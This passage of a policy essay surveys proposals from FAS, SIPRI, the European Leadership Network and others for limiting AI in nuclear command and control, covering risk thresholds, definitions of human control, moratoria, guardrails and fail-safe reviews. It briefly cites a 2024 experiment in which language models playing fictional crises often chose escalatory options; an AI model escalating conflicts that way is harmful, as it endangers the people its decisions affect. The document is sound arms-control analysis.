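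The limit covers all such faults added together. FAS counts more than 200 components in NC3. If each could start just one accident, and all were equally dangerous, the chance of an accident from each would have to stay below 1 in 2 billion a year. Testing components one at a time is also not enough, because they can fail in combination, and 200 components can form 19,900 pairs. McDonnell and colleagues give the example of a program that misreads enemy air defences and passes its results to another that plans bomber routes. Each program might pass its own test, and the problem could be missed if nobody tested them together.

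The Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* calls for a thorough examination of AI in every element of nuclear decision-making. Jon Wolfsthal, who ran FAS's work on global risks, thinks it may be more productive to begin with the uses that most informed observers already consider too dangerous or too hard to judge. Starting there would make the job manageable, but an assessment could cover the sensor and the algorithm and still miss smaller things like screen design. Wolfsthal points out that a green box reading "missile fueling identified" would affect a leader very differently from a flashing red one reading "missile launch preparation detected."

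### Estimating what has never happened

Reactor engineers have records of how often pumps and valves fail, but nobody has comparable records for AI in a nuclear crisis. No state has ever launched a nuclear weapon by accident, but if the yearly chance of an accidental launch had been constant for 80 years, that history would rule out, with 95 percent confidence, only chances above about 1 in 27. (With a yearly chance p, the probability of 80 years without an accidental launch is (1 − p)^80, which falls to 5 percent when p is about 0.037.) Saltini and Pan's limit is about 370,000 times lower than 1 in 27.

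An event tree partly solves this problem, because analysts can study each branch without waiting for a nuclear accident. But the most important branches involve frightened people under time pressure, and Saltini and Pan concede that the method handles human behaviour and organisations poorly. They would therefore keep several layers of safeguards whatever the calculation showed.

They also accept that states may be unable to quantify the risk with confidence, or may find that even the lowest achievable risk is too high. They think the attempt would still be worthwhile because it would expose how inadequate a bare promise of human control is. This argument is only partly convincing, because if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can show whether a system with a human in the loop is safe or unsafe. A government could also fill in the tree with guesses and announce that it had met the limit,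 which would create the same false sense of security that Saltini and Pan see in promises of human control.

Their broader goal, that AI should not make nuclear use more likely, may be easier to test than the number. If a new tool changes only one branch of the tree, the unknown probabilities on the other branches cancel out in a comparison with the old system. Suppose officers fail to recognize 5 of every 100 planted false alarms with the old display and 10 with the new one. The risk along that path doubles, whatever the other probabilities are. The Pentagon could measure this in exercises, although officers who know that no missiles are coming may behave differently. The comparison doesn't work when a tool changes several branches at once, as software that merges satellite and radar data would.

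## SIPRI's proposals for limits and for defining human control

SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, has worked since about 2018 on which limits rival states should accept together. No American test can settle that question. The Pentagon can compare an old warning display with a new one on its own, but China and Russia would learn nothing from the comparison unless Washington shared it.

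### Workshops in three regions

SIPRI's first project on the subject, which ran for two years with funding from the Carnegie Corporation of New York, brought AI specialists together with scholars and practitioners of nuclear strategy and arms control. They met in Sweden to discuss the Euro-Atlantic region, in China to discuss East Asia, in Sri Lanka to discuss South Asia, and in New York to discuss all three. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Strategic Stability and Nuclear Risk* (Boulanin 2019) collected the Euro-Atlantic experts' essays, and SIPRI followed it with volumes on East and South Asia. The project ended in June 2020 with a report whose five authors took sole responsibility for its views, so the report is not evidence that the Chinese or Pakistani participants endorsed its proposals.

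In *Artificial Intelligence, Strategic Stability and Nuclear Risk* (2020), Boulanin, Saalman and colleagues expected the same technology to have different effects in different regions. If a dominant power improves its nuclear forces with AI, a weaker rival may stop trusting its own ability to retaliate. If the weaker state does so instead, the two may become more equally vulnerable, which could make a first strike less tempting for both. The effects are even harder to predict among three or more rivals, since software that reassured India about China could alarm Pakistan.

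Boulanin and colleagues also concluded that AI could do harm before anyone deployed it. A government that watches a rival invest heavily in AI, even for non-nuclear purposes, may fear for its future ability to retaliate. It might respond by putting its weapons on higher alert or automating part of its launch procedure, even if the rival's programme never produced anything useful. But the researchers found it hard to imagine AI alone setting off a nuclear war, and thought that political tension, poor communication and misread signals would matter at least as much.

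Boulanin and colleagues recommended that governments and companies learn more about the risks, and that nuclear-armed states be more open with each other about AI. They also wanted states to cooperate on AI's technical problems and on ways it could help arms control, and to discuss and agree on concrete limits to AI in nuclear forces. The call for limits was tentative, as their summary described them as a "possible" measure and named no use that states should give up. They had reason to be cautious, because relations among the nuclear powers were getting worse and AI is much harder to limit than missiles, which inspectors can count. AI is a collection of techniques that engineers can add to almost any weapon. In SIPRI's *Recent advances in artificial intelligence contribute to nuclear risk*, which announced the report, co-author Petr Topychkanov warned against overestimating the danger but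 also against "the risk of doing nothing".

### Beyond the human in the loop

Five years later, several nuclear-armed governments had promised to keep people in control of nuclear use, but little else about AI in their nuclear forces. Su, Chernavskikh and Wan (March 2025) argued in *Advancing Governance at the Nexus of Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* that these promises were too narrow. A promise about the launch decision mainly addresses the risk that a state will use nuclear weapons without meaning to. It does little to limit AI in the surveillance, analysis and planning that lead up to the decision.

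They doubted that any single rule could cover all those uses, because a rule that suits early warning may make no sense for a delivery vehicle. A limit on a model's technical characteristics would soon be out of date, because developers keep making smaller models more capable. Militaries can also easily adapt civilian software. In 2024, the Chinese military built an intelligence analysis tool from a language model that the American company Meta had made publicly available.

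Su and colleagues therefore proposed two tiers of limits. All nine nuclear-armed states would first commit to human control over nuclear decisions. They would then tell each other which nuclear systems they least want AI in, and set technical red lines for those systems. National rules would cover military AI that is outside nuclear forces but affects them, such as software for missile defence or underwater surveillance. The general commitment could stay the same for decades while states revised the red lines as the technology changed. Some governments and experts want a similar structure for autonomous conventional weapons, which would ban certain types and restrict the rest.

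Su and colleagues did not draft a red line, which is the weak point of their proposal. A red line might, for example, forbid software from merging satellite and radar data before officers had looked at each separately. That would be precise enough to debate, but it would also require a government to discuss how its warning system works.

### How a conventional war could turn nuclear

In *Impact of Military Artificial Intelligence on Nuclear Escalation Risk* (June 2025), Vladislav Chernavskikh and Jules Palayer of SIPRI argued that even strict limits on nuclear systems would miss part of the danger, because conventional and nuclear forces share equipment, a problem known as entanglement. American early-warning satellites watch for both kinds of attack, and Russia's Iskander system fires missiles that can carry either kind of warhead.

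AI can enter a conventional war through decision-support software. Chernavskikh and Palayer distinguish programs that describe a situation, programs that predict what will happen next and programs that recommend a response. Suppose two nuclear-armed states are fighting, and one side's software merges drone and satellite data to show enemy missile launchers leaving their base. Another program estimates that the launchers are about to fire. A third recommends destroying them within ten minutes, together with the command post that directs them. The commander cannot trace how the programs reached their results and has no time to try, so he approves the strike. But the launchers can carry nuclear warheads, and the command post also serves nuclear forces. The strike looks to the enemy's leader like the start of an attack on his nuclear deterrent, and he may launch the nuclear weapons he has left.

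In this example, people approved every action and neither side had put AI into its nuclear forces, so a pledge to keep humans in control of nuclear use would not have prevented any of it.

Chernavskikh and Palayer are especially doubtful about prediction. A program can calculate where a ballistic missile will land because the missile obeys physical laws, but it can only estimate an enemy's intentions from behaviour that may be ambiguous or deliberately misleading. Users may also overrate a language model because it converses so easily. Chernavskikh and Palayer cite a 2024 experiment in which language models playing out fictional crises often chose escalatory options, and nobody could establish why. Developers have since replaced those models, so the experiment is better evidence that language models can favour escalation than of how often current ones would.

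They also expect AI to speed up war and leave leaders less time to think. As with the faster launch orders CNA considered, the time saved helps a leader only if neither side uses it to act sooner, and in a war neither side can be sure the other will wait.

AI can also help conventional weapons find and destroy nuclear forces, including submarines as well as the mobile launchers that CNA considered. This threat puts pressure on a state to fire early in a crisis. In peacetime, it gives the state reason to keep its weapons on higher alert or announce more circumstances in which it would use them. Better testing does not solve this problem, because the threat grows as the software improves.

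Chernavskikh and Palayer expect large and varied arsenals to stay fairly secure in the near term, because a successful strike would have to destroy silos, airbases and submarines more or less at once. The smaller forces of India, Pakistan and North Korea are more exposed. Procedures also affect the risk. Russia and the United States keep weapons ready to launch within minutes, so a mistaken assessment could quickly lead to disaster. China and India typically store warheads apart from their launchers in peacetime, which leaves more time to discover an error. Requiring several people to authorise nuclear use would also help, although in the United States that would mean ending the president's sole authority.

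The war in Ukraine offers some evidence for these mechanisms. Ukraine has used AI-enabled drones against Russian early-warning radar and bomber bases, and Russia's 2024 nuclear doctrine lists drones among the aerospace attacks that might justify nuclear use. But Russia has not responded to the strikes with nuclear weapons, so damage to nuclear-related forces does not always lead to nuclear war.

In May 2025 India fired BrahMos cruise missiles at a Pakistani airbase near nuclear command centres. An adviser to Pakistan's prime minister said his country had 30 to 45 seconds to judge whether an incoming missile carried a nuclear warhead. SIPRI researchers think this gives Pakistan an incentive to use AI to respond faster. That is plausible, but the missile's speed and the short distance are enough to explain the lack of time, without any AI in the missile.

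### What states mean by human control

If people can approve every step and still stumble into nuclear war, much depends on what governments mean when they promise human control. Su, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus*, compared official statements, policy documents and expert writings from the nuclear-armed states. The German Foreign Office paid for the work, which came out in October 2025. Much of the language comes from UN talks on autonomous conventional weapons, and most governments describe the human role differently when the weapons are nuclear:

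| State | Conventional weapons | Nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" | A human in the loop for all actions critical to informing and executing the president's decisions |
| United Kingdom | Human involvement depends on the weapon and the circumstances | Human control and involvement in all actions critical to informing and executing a decision on use |
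| France | People remain responsible, within a clear chain of command | Same wording as the United Kingdom |
| Pakistan | Supervision, restrictions on operation and a national body to investigate failures | Has endorsed the same wording |
| China | Each state should have a way to hold people accountable | Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons |
| Russia | Rejects "meaningful" control as a subject for negotiation | No clear official position by October 2025 |

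India, Israel and North Korea had no clear official position on AI in nuclear forces either.

The Chinese wording covers only the decision itself, while the wording that Britain, France and Pakistan share also covers actions that inform the decision. For example, a program that classifies a radar track as a missile informs the president's decision. Under the shared wording, a person would have to be involved in that classification if it counts as "critical", but under the Chinese wording a machine could do it alone. The broader promise still leaves a large gap, because no government has fully spelled out which actions are critical.

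In China, "nuclear command, control and communications" (NC3) refers mainly to the software used in technical command systems, while the American definition covers everything from awareness of an attack to the direction of forces. The two governments could therefore agree to restrict AI in NC3 but have different ideas of what the restriction covers.

Experts and governments also disagree about what the person has to be able to do. Many experts want "meaningful" control, but Russia considers it inappropriate to negotiate over degrees of human involvement. American officials prefer "judgment" for conventional weapons because nobody can steer every missile until it hits. A commander can exercise judgment before firing, and the weapon can then guide itself.

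If a state applied that standard to nuclear forces, a leader who approved an automated retaliation plan in peacetime could claim to have exercised judgment over it. The United States avoids this by promising to keep a human in the loop for nuclear weapons. Russia's May 2026 declaration gives human judgment a decisive role. This fills part of the gap that Su and colleagues had found, but it is unclear whether the declaration would rule out a system like Perimeter. In December 2024, the commander of Russia's missile forces called replacing people in nuclear decisions "currently impractical" because the technology was not fully studied, which leaves open what Russia would do once it had studied the technology.

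The UN talks have produced a more exact description of human control. The operator should know enough about the weapon and its surroundings to comply with international law, and should be able to limit its tasks, targets, area and time of operation, change its mission and switch it off. This description suits drones better than presidential briefings, because switching off a system does not undo the effect of a false summary that a leader has already read. Su and colleagues sensibly suggest discussing human control for nuclear systems separately, function by function.

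Some officials from states without nuclear weapons object to the principle itself, saying in closed meetings that a promise to let humans decide on nuclear use could make such a decision seem legitimate. According to the October report, these doubts led the United States to leave the principle out of a 2023 declaration on military AI. The March paper had reported only that American consultations with allies showed a need for "much more discussion". Because the objectors spoke in private, outsiders cannot tell how many governments share their view. Adding a sentence that the promise does not endorse nuclear use would answer the objection as stated, but it would not satisfy governments that see risk reduction in general as a way to make nuclear arsenals normal and put off disarmament.

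### Practical steps, and what they would cost

Su and colleagues want each state to start with domestic measures. Fail-safe reviews, in which a state examines how its own weapons could be used by accident or without authorization, should cover AI model failures and threats to information security. Regulators could impose stricter standards on riskier uses, as the European Union's AI Act does for civilian software. They also suggest a shutdown mechanism, modelled on a promise that technology companies made at a 2024 summit in Seoul. This would work for a vehicle that its operators can recall, but early warning systems would need a reliable backup, since switching off a sensor network in a crisis could leave a government unable to detect an attack when it most feared one.

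Other steps require nuclear-armed states to cooperate. They could tell each other which features of AI they find destabilising, publish their plans for AI in nuclear forces and set up hotlines for incidents that involve it. They could also agree on rules of conduct. The United States and the Soviet Union did this for naval encounters in 1972, and Su and colleagues think similar rules could govern autonomous vessels and other AI-enabled forces. One advantage of such rules is that a navy can detect an underwater drone following its submarine too closely without inspecting the drone's code. However, the rules would not restrict software that finds the submarine by analysing old sonar recordings on shore.

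The most ambitious proposal is an international ban on autonomous nuclear weapon systems. Hruby and Miller wanted a ban only until the technology was proven, but Su and colleagues set no such condition. They add that the ban might have to cover every platform that can carry both nuclear and conventional weapons, because a state could otherwise call its system conventional and put nuclear weapons on it later. They cite the ban as an example of a concrete goal that is easy to achieve soon, partly because no state is thought to operate such a weapon yet.

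The new ban looks harder to achieve on closer inspection, partly because including dual-capable platforms would restrict autonomous conventional aircraft and vessels that militaries want. Poseidon is another obstacle, as it was for Hruby and Miller's ban. Covering it would require Russia to give up a weapon it has spent years developing, while excluding it would leave out the weapon that most obviously prompted the ban.

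All of SIPRI's work faces the same trade-off between how much a limit restricts states and how likely they are to accept it. In March, Su and colleagues conceded that keeping a human in the loop became the common principle because it doesn't require nuclear-armed states to fundamentally change what they do. They expected that any multilateral rules in the short to medium term would also have to avoid requiring such change. Their own red lines are hard to reconcile with this, because they would affect forces that all nine states are modernising. States that feel weaker than their rivals may be especially willing to accept AI's risks to catch up.

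The difficulty of verification makes the trade-off worse. Adding AI to a weapon need not change anything an inspector can see, and Su and colleagues consider the necessary access to nuclear systems "practically impossible", even between states that cooperate. This may not matter much for the narrowest promise, since a state gains little by secretly letting a machine decide on nuclear war. But a state that secretly broke a limit on submarine-hunting software could gain a real military advantage, so its rivals have good reason to refuse a limit they cannot check.

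In March 2025, SIPRI's researchers wrote that a separate forum for AI and nuclear weapons could be valuable, but by October they considered one unrealistic. The P5 exclude four nuclear-armed states, so Su and colleagues now look to broader existing meetings, including an American-founded nuclear disarmament initiative that brings together officials from more than 40 countries.

Chernavskikh and Palayer take the widest view of the danger but recommend fairly modest measures: better training for people who use military AI, checks against independent sources, hotlines, and advance notice of military activities. States could adopt these without opening their command systems to anyone, and the measures might well prevent a war that began with a faulty assessment. They would do much less about submarine hunting, because a state whose submarines really have become easy to find is assessing the threat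 correctly.

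## The European Leadership Network's pause and the Firebreaks project

The European Leadership Network (ELN) is a London organisation that connects more than 300 past, present and future European leaders. In its 2023 report *AI and nuclear command, control and communications*, Alice Saltini proposed that the P5 keep large language models and similar systems out of the most sensitive parts of NC3 until researchers had solved the models' main technical problems. Her proposal came close to the kind of red line that SIPRI's researchers called for in March 2025 but did not draft.

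### Experts from five nuclear powers

Most published research on AI in nuclear command was about the United States. To find out what the other four states wanted, the ELN commissioned non-governmental experts to survey Chinese, French, Russian and British writing and present their findings at a workshop. For the United States, Saltini relied on public documents. Experts from all five countries, some of them from defence or private companies, met at a second workshop to work out recommendations. They also took part in two tabletop exercises about crises in which they believed an adversary had put AI into its NC3 or was using AI-enhanced tools. The US State Department's arms control bureau paid for the project, as it had for CNA's study.

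The surveys are better evidence about rival states than a workshop with only American participants would be, but much of their content is expert opinion. Every entry for Russia in Saltini's comparison of possible uses comes from unofficial sources.

She found that all five states saw value in AI for warning, intelligence, communications and decision support. None appeared to accept full automation of nuclear decisions, and each feared that a rival would adopt advanced models first. But the states approached the subject differently. French officials hardly discussed AI in connection with nuclear weapons, partly because they thought the technology immature and partly because France's nuclear debate is conservative. Some Russian analysts wanted AI throughout the command structure, and Russian experts wrote about using it to plan retaliation and perhaps to send launch orders semi-automatically.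 China wanted nuclear-weapon states not to use AI-enabled systems to strike each other's nuclear forces, and a promise to keep humans in control would not prevent such strikes.

In the exercises, many players used traditional systems instead of the AI tools, both for early warning and for analysing data. Younger players seemed more willing to trust the software, but Saltini does not report how many people played, so the age difference is best treated as an impression. The Institute for Security and Technology had found in its own exercise that players had more confidence in human advice than in a machine's. People who attend workshops on the dangers of AI are probably warier of it than the average duty officer, so these results may understate the risk of automation bias.

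### Which models, and for which tasks

Saltini based her proposed restrictions mainly on the type of model. A ban on AI in early warning would cover rules-based programs that militaries have used since the Cold War. She was worried about recent deep-learning models, which pass data through many layers of artificial neurons. She considered the riskiest to be language models and other foundation models, which developers train on huge datasets and then adapt to many jobs. These models are opaque, vulnerable to attack and prone to hallucination, whatever job they are used for. A list of forbidden tasks would also be hard to keep up to date, because the models can attempt almost any task.

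But the task still matters, and on this point the report is inconsistent. In the summary, Saltini asks for a moratorium on putting high-risk models into NC3 at all. In the body of the report, she limits it to the areas where integration is most dangerous. She ranks the areas by how much harm a failure could do:

| Impact | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Low | Monitoring the health of systems, finding communication routes, training |
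| Moderate | Analysing sensor data, cyber defence, logistics |
| High | Suggesting responses in a crisis, spotting launch preparations, identifying targets |
| Very high | Autonomous retaliation |

The summary's version would bar a language model even from helping to train missile crews. The narrower version would allow that but would bar the model from drafting the president's options. The narrower version also depends heavily on the ranking, which is debatable. Software that looks for launch preparations does so by analysing sensor data, so it could be ranked either moderate or high.

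Saltini points out that specialised models can be dangerous too, such as an image-recognition model that is opaque, prone to error and used on satellite pictures. She therefore suggests that the P5 develop a scoring system and apply the moratorium to any model that scores as high-risk. The score would reflect how transparent, versatile, capable, scalable and reliable a model is, where in NC3 it would work and how much it would do without supervision. She doesn't say how to weigh these factors against each other, which is a problem because she treats greater capability as a source of risk. If developers made a model more accurate but harder to understand, its score could rise or fall.

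The pause would probably restrict little of what the Pentagon does in its nuclear forces today. Paul Scharre and Michael Depp, two defence analysts interviewed for War on the Rocks' *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (2026), think that AI in nuclear operations has been a lower priority than other military uses. The nuclear work they mention is in cybersecurity, which Saltini ranks as moderate. The pause would restrict the military later if it wanted the tablet that Austin Long imagined, once the tablet's software began to recommend courses of action. It would not affect the AI that the Pentagon has used for intelligence analysis and planning in its operations in Iran, because that software is outside NC3.

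Saltini would end the moratorium only if the models became "entirely interpretable" and their technical risks were solved. According to her later policy brief, *Assessing the implications of integrating AI in nuclear decision-making systems* (2025), no technique could make a large, complex model interpretable without making it perform worse. Her conditions therefore make the pause close to a permanent ban. Hruby and Miller had asked only that autonomous weapons be understood and proven before states lifted their ban.

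The 2025 brief instead recommends thresholds, which are limits on the risk a state may accept from a given model in a given job. The numerical ceiling that Saltini and Pan proposed in December 2024 is one example. Governments are more likely to agree to a threshold than to a pause because it lets them adopt the safer uses, but someone has to measure the risk first. The main attraction of the pause was that it could start before anyone knew how to measure that risk.

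The 2023 recommendations also included a central laboratory where the P5 would test their AI applications together by trying to break them. A state seems unlikely to agree to this, since its rivals would learn how to fool its software. A "fear mapping", in which each state explains which uses of AI by others alarm it most, would reveal much less.

### A checklist for defence ministries

In July 2024, the European Leadership Network (ELN) published *A Guardrails and Self-Assessment (GSA) Framework for Emerging and Disruptive Technologies (EDTs)*, which offers advice that a government could follow without waiting for its rivals. The framework covers drones, anti-satellite weapons, cyberattacks, deepfakes and quantum technologies as well as AI, because the ELN is concerned with their combined effect on nuclear decisions. It sorts 14 risks into three groups. Technology-inherent risks, such as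 malfunction, come from the technology's own limits. Operational risks, such as overreliance and lack of training, come from the people who use the technology and the conditions they work in. Strategic risks, such as the erosion of trust between states, threaten stability or the balance of power.

For each risk, the ELN recommends measures it calls guardrails. Some are assessments, in which the state keeps examining the technology's effects. Others are training, best practices for officials and operators, or unilateral pledges by the state. These labels don't indicate a measure's importance, since keeping launch authority away from machines and encrypting data are both listed as best practices. Each guardrail comes with open questions for the government to answer about itself, such as how it validates a system's accuracy.

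To apply the questions to an example, suppose an air force wants to add a neural network to its early-warning satellites. An older rules-based program already flags missile launches but misses some new types that the network can recognise. The air force cannot trace how the network reaches its results.

The ELN first asks about malfunction, including which metrics and benchmarks the state uses to judge success in testing. The developers reply that the network mistakes a harmless heat source for a missile only once in 100,000 cases. If the satellites see 1,000 such heat sources a day, that is a false alarm every 100 days on average. The air force must also say which functions need a backup. It could keep the old program and the ground radars running separately, so that officers can check the network's warnings against them.

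On cyberattacks, the ELN asks how the state looks for weaknesses and how it establishes what normal behaviour is, so that it can notice deviations. Testers should therefore try to break into the computers and to trick the network with false heat signatures. They would also need a record of the network's ordinary errors, because otherwise nobody could tell those errors from an attack.

The operational questions concern the crews, and the ELN asks for measurable signs of overreliance, including patterns in their behavior. The air force could record how long officers spend checking each alert and how often they overrule the software. Accepting every alert within seconds suggests automation bias. But officers who have seen a false alarm every few months for years may dismiss a real one, so the air force should look for both problems.

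The strategic questions are the most awkward. The ELN wants states to define a system's permitted uses and keep to them for as long as it is in service. If the air force approved the network for detecting launches, it would have to test and approve the network again before using it to predict where missiles will land. The ELN also asks how open a state has been with allies and adversaries about its fail-safe measures. Telling a rival that officers can switch to a manual procedure might reassure it, but the air force would not want to reveal which heat signatures confuse the network.

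After working through the framework, the air force has a useful list of tests to run but does not know whether to deploy the network. The framework sets no passing standard, and no outsider reviews the answers. In one of its pledges, states publicly commit to keeping these technologies out of NC3 unless they are reliable, transparent and trustworthy. Read literally, this rules out the network, because nobody can trace its reasoning. That makes the pledge a version of Saltini's pause that a state could adopt alone. But many of the other guardrails are ways of managing systems whose outputs are uncertain, so the ELN presumably did not expect governments to read the pledge so strictly.

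Saltini offers a clearer standard in the 2025 brief, which discusses a similar opaque image model. She thinks the model could be beneficial if its developers had largely dealt with hallucination and hacking and if it ran alongside other systems. Her condition is that a failure of the AI must never have catastrophic consequences, so the radar data would have to reach officers without passing through the network. But no test can prove that a failure will never be catastrophic, and a government that applied this standard would soon be back to estimating probabilities.

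### The Non-Proliferation Treaty as a forum

After leaving the ELN, Saltini wrote the 2025 brief for a seminar of an EU-backed network of think tanks. She asked the European Union to raise nuclear risks at international summits on military AI, fund research into thresholds and bring AI into Non-Proliferation Treaty meetings. Under that treaty, states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them, and the P5 promise to pursue disarmament. Members normally review the treaty every five years and hold preparatory meetings in between.

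She gave three reasons for using the treaty. States see AI as a strategic advantage, which could make them rely more on nuclear weapons and weaken the promise to disarm. AI could also affect how inspectors verify compliance. Finally, states without nuclear weapons would also suffer from a nuclear war, so they should have a say. She suggested that the EU submit a working paper before the 2026 review conference and hold events alongside the official sessions, as Germany did in 2024. She thought the EU was well placed to lead because it had passed a comprehensive AI law, although that law regulates civilian software. The EU would also have needed to win the support of France, whose officials had avoided the subject.

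Lindsay Rand had warned against this approach six months earlier in *The Risk of Bringing AI Discussions Into High-Level Nuclear Dialogues* (2024). Rand, a researcher at Stanford and the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, was responding to a preparatory meeting in Geneva, where diplomats who agreed on little else seemed united in wanting to discuss AI. Many hoped that a shared worry would revive cooperation, but she thought existing disputes were more likely to stall talks on AI too. Russia had repeatedly refused arms control talks with the United States by linking them to the war in Ukraine. In the same way, a state could refuse to discuss AI in its command system until a rival gave up missiles that threatened its ability to retaliate, a concession even harder to get than progress on AI.

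Rand also worried that vague talk about AI would exaggerate its powers and encourage an arms race. She preferred a separate forum where technical experts would begin with narrow subjects, such as using AI to verify an agreement from satellite images, and leave AI in nuclear command for later. Her model was the UN expert group on autonomous weapons, though she acknowledged that it had failed to agree on definitions. SIPRI's researchers concluded in October 2025 that a separate forum on AI and nuclear weapons was unrealistic.

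Her objection is strong against negotiating limits in the treaty's meetings, where one state can hold up agreement, but much weaker against national statements, which need no other state's consent. The United States made such a statement at the 2026 review conference, when it promised to keep a human in the loop. In her 2023 report, Saltini recommended that the P5 describe their plans for managing AI risks in national reports to these meetings, and other states could not easily use linkage to block that either. But four of the nine nuclear-armed states would be missing, because India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the treaty and North Korea announced its withdrawal.

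### Firebreaks

The ELN, the Arms Control Association and the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab are now partners in the Firebreaks project, which applies an idea from forestry to AI in nuclear operations. A firebreak is a strip of cleared ground that keeps a fire from spreading. The Carnegie Corporation of New York, a foundation separate from the Carnegie Endowment, funds the project.

On the European Leadership Network's *Firebreaks* web page, the project's partners argue that analysts have studied the risks at length but that their recommendations have been "tentative and scattershot". The partners consider it necessary to keep a human in the loop but think this cannot prevent every kind of accident. *Beyond a Human "In the Loop"*, an issue brief by the Arms Control Association (2024), had made a similar complaint, arguing that none of the main international initiatives dealt adequately with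 decision-support software.

The project has three stages. First, specialists in AI policy and nuclear operations draw up a menu of specific measures. The partners then use tabletop exercises and other feedback to judge whether the measures would be adequate and suitable for the United States. Finally, they ask experts on other countries' nuclear operations whether the measures would work there. The ELN uses its European contacts to find these experts.

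The project page and the Arms Control Association's short notice, *Firebreaks*, promise a "comprehensive menu of specific options" but do not contain one. The measures named on the project page, fail-safe reviews and an appropriate level of human control, come from the ELN's earlier guardrails. The Arms Control Association also announced a public briefing for 11 September 2026 on reducing the risks of AI in nuclear operations, but its notice, *Addressing the Growing Threats Posed by AI in Nuclear Operations* (2026), does not describe the briefing as part of Firebreaks.

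The proposals that the association's director has made under his own name are, for now, the best guide to what the menu might include. In *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, Kimball (2026) suggests that nuclear-armed states hold technical talks on automated firebreaks, which would block AI-enabled actions that lead to nuclear escalation. He also wants independent audits of how militaries use AI in nuclear operations. His firebreaks are devices inside the command system. The project uses the word more loosely, for any measure that prevents the worst harms, and the Federation of American Scientists used it for a rule against function creep.

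Kimball does not describe how an automated firebreak would work. One simple design would be a one-way link that lets an analysis program receive sensor data but gives it no route to the network that carries launch orders. Another would be a gate that rejects any order without a code that only an authorised person can supply. The one-way link looks like an easy choice because it does not restrict the people who give orders. The gate is harder to accept, since a faulty one could stop a genuine order from the president.

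Neither device would stop a misled president from supplying a valid code. John Shanahan, a retired general and the first director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, has warned that software that combines many sources may give leaders false confidence in what they see. A barrier against such false confidence would have to hold back information, for example until a second, independent source confirmed it, but it would also hold back true warnings during a real attack.

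Tabletop exercises could show whether players notice such a delay and whether they try to get around it, but not how the whole command system would behave. Shanahan, writing for the Arms Control Association in 2025, called exercises and simulations "crucial, yet insufficient", because no current model captures the complexity of that system in a real crisis.

The order of the stages may also cause trouble. In 2023 the ELN began with how each of the P5 saw the problem, whereas Firebreaks starts with measures for the United States and then examines whether they suit other countries. This makes sense if the aim is to change American policy. But a barrier that takes up one of an American president's ten minutes might be unusable in Pakistan, which by its own account had less than a minute to judge an incoming Indian missile.

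## Fail-safe reviews and five-power roundtables with Russian experts

In a fail-safe review, each government examines its own nuclear forces for ways in which someone could use a weapon by accident, by mistake or without authority, and decides for itself what to fix. This lets countries choose different safeguards, since one that suits the United States may be useless in Pakistan. Prominent Russians and Americans were still jointly proposing such reviews a year after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. Experts from the two countries also met at roundtables with Chinese, British and French colleagues, and by 2024 those meetings were mainly about AI.

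### The Euro-Atlantic group and its Russian members

The Euro-Atlantic Security Leadership Group's *Advancing Global Nuclear “Fail-Safe”* (2023) urged every nuclear-armed state to review its safeguards. The group is an unofficial network made up mostly of former ministers, generals and diplomats. Its five leaders released the paper at the Munich Security Conference in February 2023. They were Des Browne, a former British defence secretary; Igor Ivanov, a former Russian foreign minister; Wolfgang Ischinger, a former German ambassador; and two Americans, Ernest Moniz and former senator Sam Nunn, who co-chaired the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI). According to NTI, another 34 people from 12 countries signed. The Russian International Affairs Council, a Moscow think tank, took part in the release.

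The signatories also wanted the Russian and U.S. governments to resume the strategic stability talks they had agreed on in June 2021. The signatories thought national reviews could later lead to joint measures, including some that would give leaders more warning and more time to decide. The published summary of their statement does not mention AI.

Ivanov was no longer among the leaders when the Euro-Atlantic Security Leadership Group published *Three Essential Steps for Reversing the Slide to Nuclear War* (2025). Only one signatory was listed with Russia as their country, an independent researcher who also worked for a Ukrainian education centre in Greece. It is not clear why Ivanov dropped out. Private contacts may have continued, but without him or anyone of similar standing, the group could no longer show that influential people in Moscow shared its views.

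The remaining leaders called for no return to nuclear testing, fail-safe reviews in every nuclear-armed state, and a new commitment to the peaceful use of outer space. They now said that AI, along with cyber threats, had added to the danger of nuclear war and made the reviews more urgent.

A year later the Euro-Atlantic Security Leadership Group issued a joint statement with the ELN, NTI, the Asia-Pacific Leadership Network (a similar body of former officials and experts) and the Grandview Institution, a Beijing think tank. *Support for Preventing the Accidental, Mistaken, or Unauthorized Use* (2026) had 75 signatories, including Grandview's president, a former head of Pakistan's army and a former commander of India's nuclear forces. Only one, the same researcher, had Russia beside her name. The campaign had gained support in Asia but lost it in Russia, which together with the United States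 owns about 90 percent of the world's nuclear warheads.

The 2026 statement was also more specific about AI. The signatories warned about putting it into attack warning, threat assessment and decision-making, so they were now worried about software inside the command system as well as threats from outside it. But they asked for less than in 2025, when the group had wanted every nuclear-armed state to conduct a review "as a matter of urgency". In 2026 they wanted states to strengthen their safeguards, a process that "could include" reviews. The softer wording probably reflects what the organisers had heard since then from governments that did not want to copy the American model.

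The signatories also suggested that the P5 issue a joint statement on fail-safe measures around the time of the Non-Proliferation Treaty's review conference, which began in April 2026. The conference ended in May without an agreed document (Geo News, *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations*, 2026), but this did not prevent the five from issuing their own statement.

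### What a review looks for

*Guarding the unthinkable* (Berghofer, 2025), a policy brief for the ELN, traces the term "fail-safe" in nuclear operations to a 1958 US Air Force memorandum. The memorandum described a rule that bombers on alert could take off on a warning but would not continue to their targets without a further order. If the warning was false or the radios broke down, the bombers would turn back.

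Reviews now cover much more than bombers. In *Avoiding Nuclear War Through Nuclear Failsafe* (2024), Steven Andreasen, a former White House official who advises NTI, wrote that a review could consider national policy, such as a promise never to use nuclear weapons first, or procedures, such as limits on the president's power to order a launch alone. It could also examine weapon design, including whether a terrorist could set off a stolen bomb and whether the military could destroy a missile it had launched by mistake. Some of these changes would be very controversial in Washington, so a review free to recommend them would be political as well as technical.

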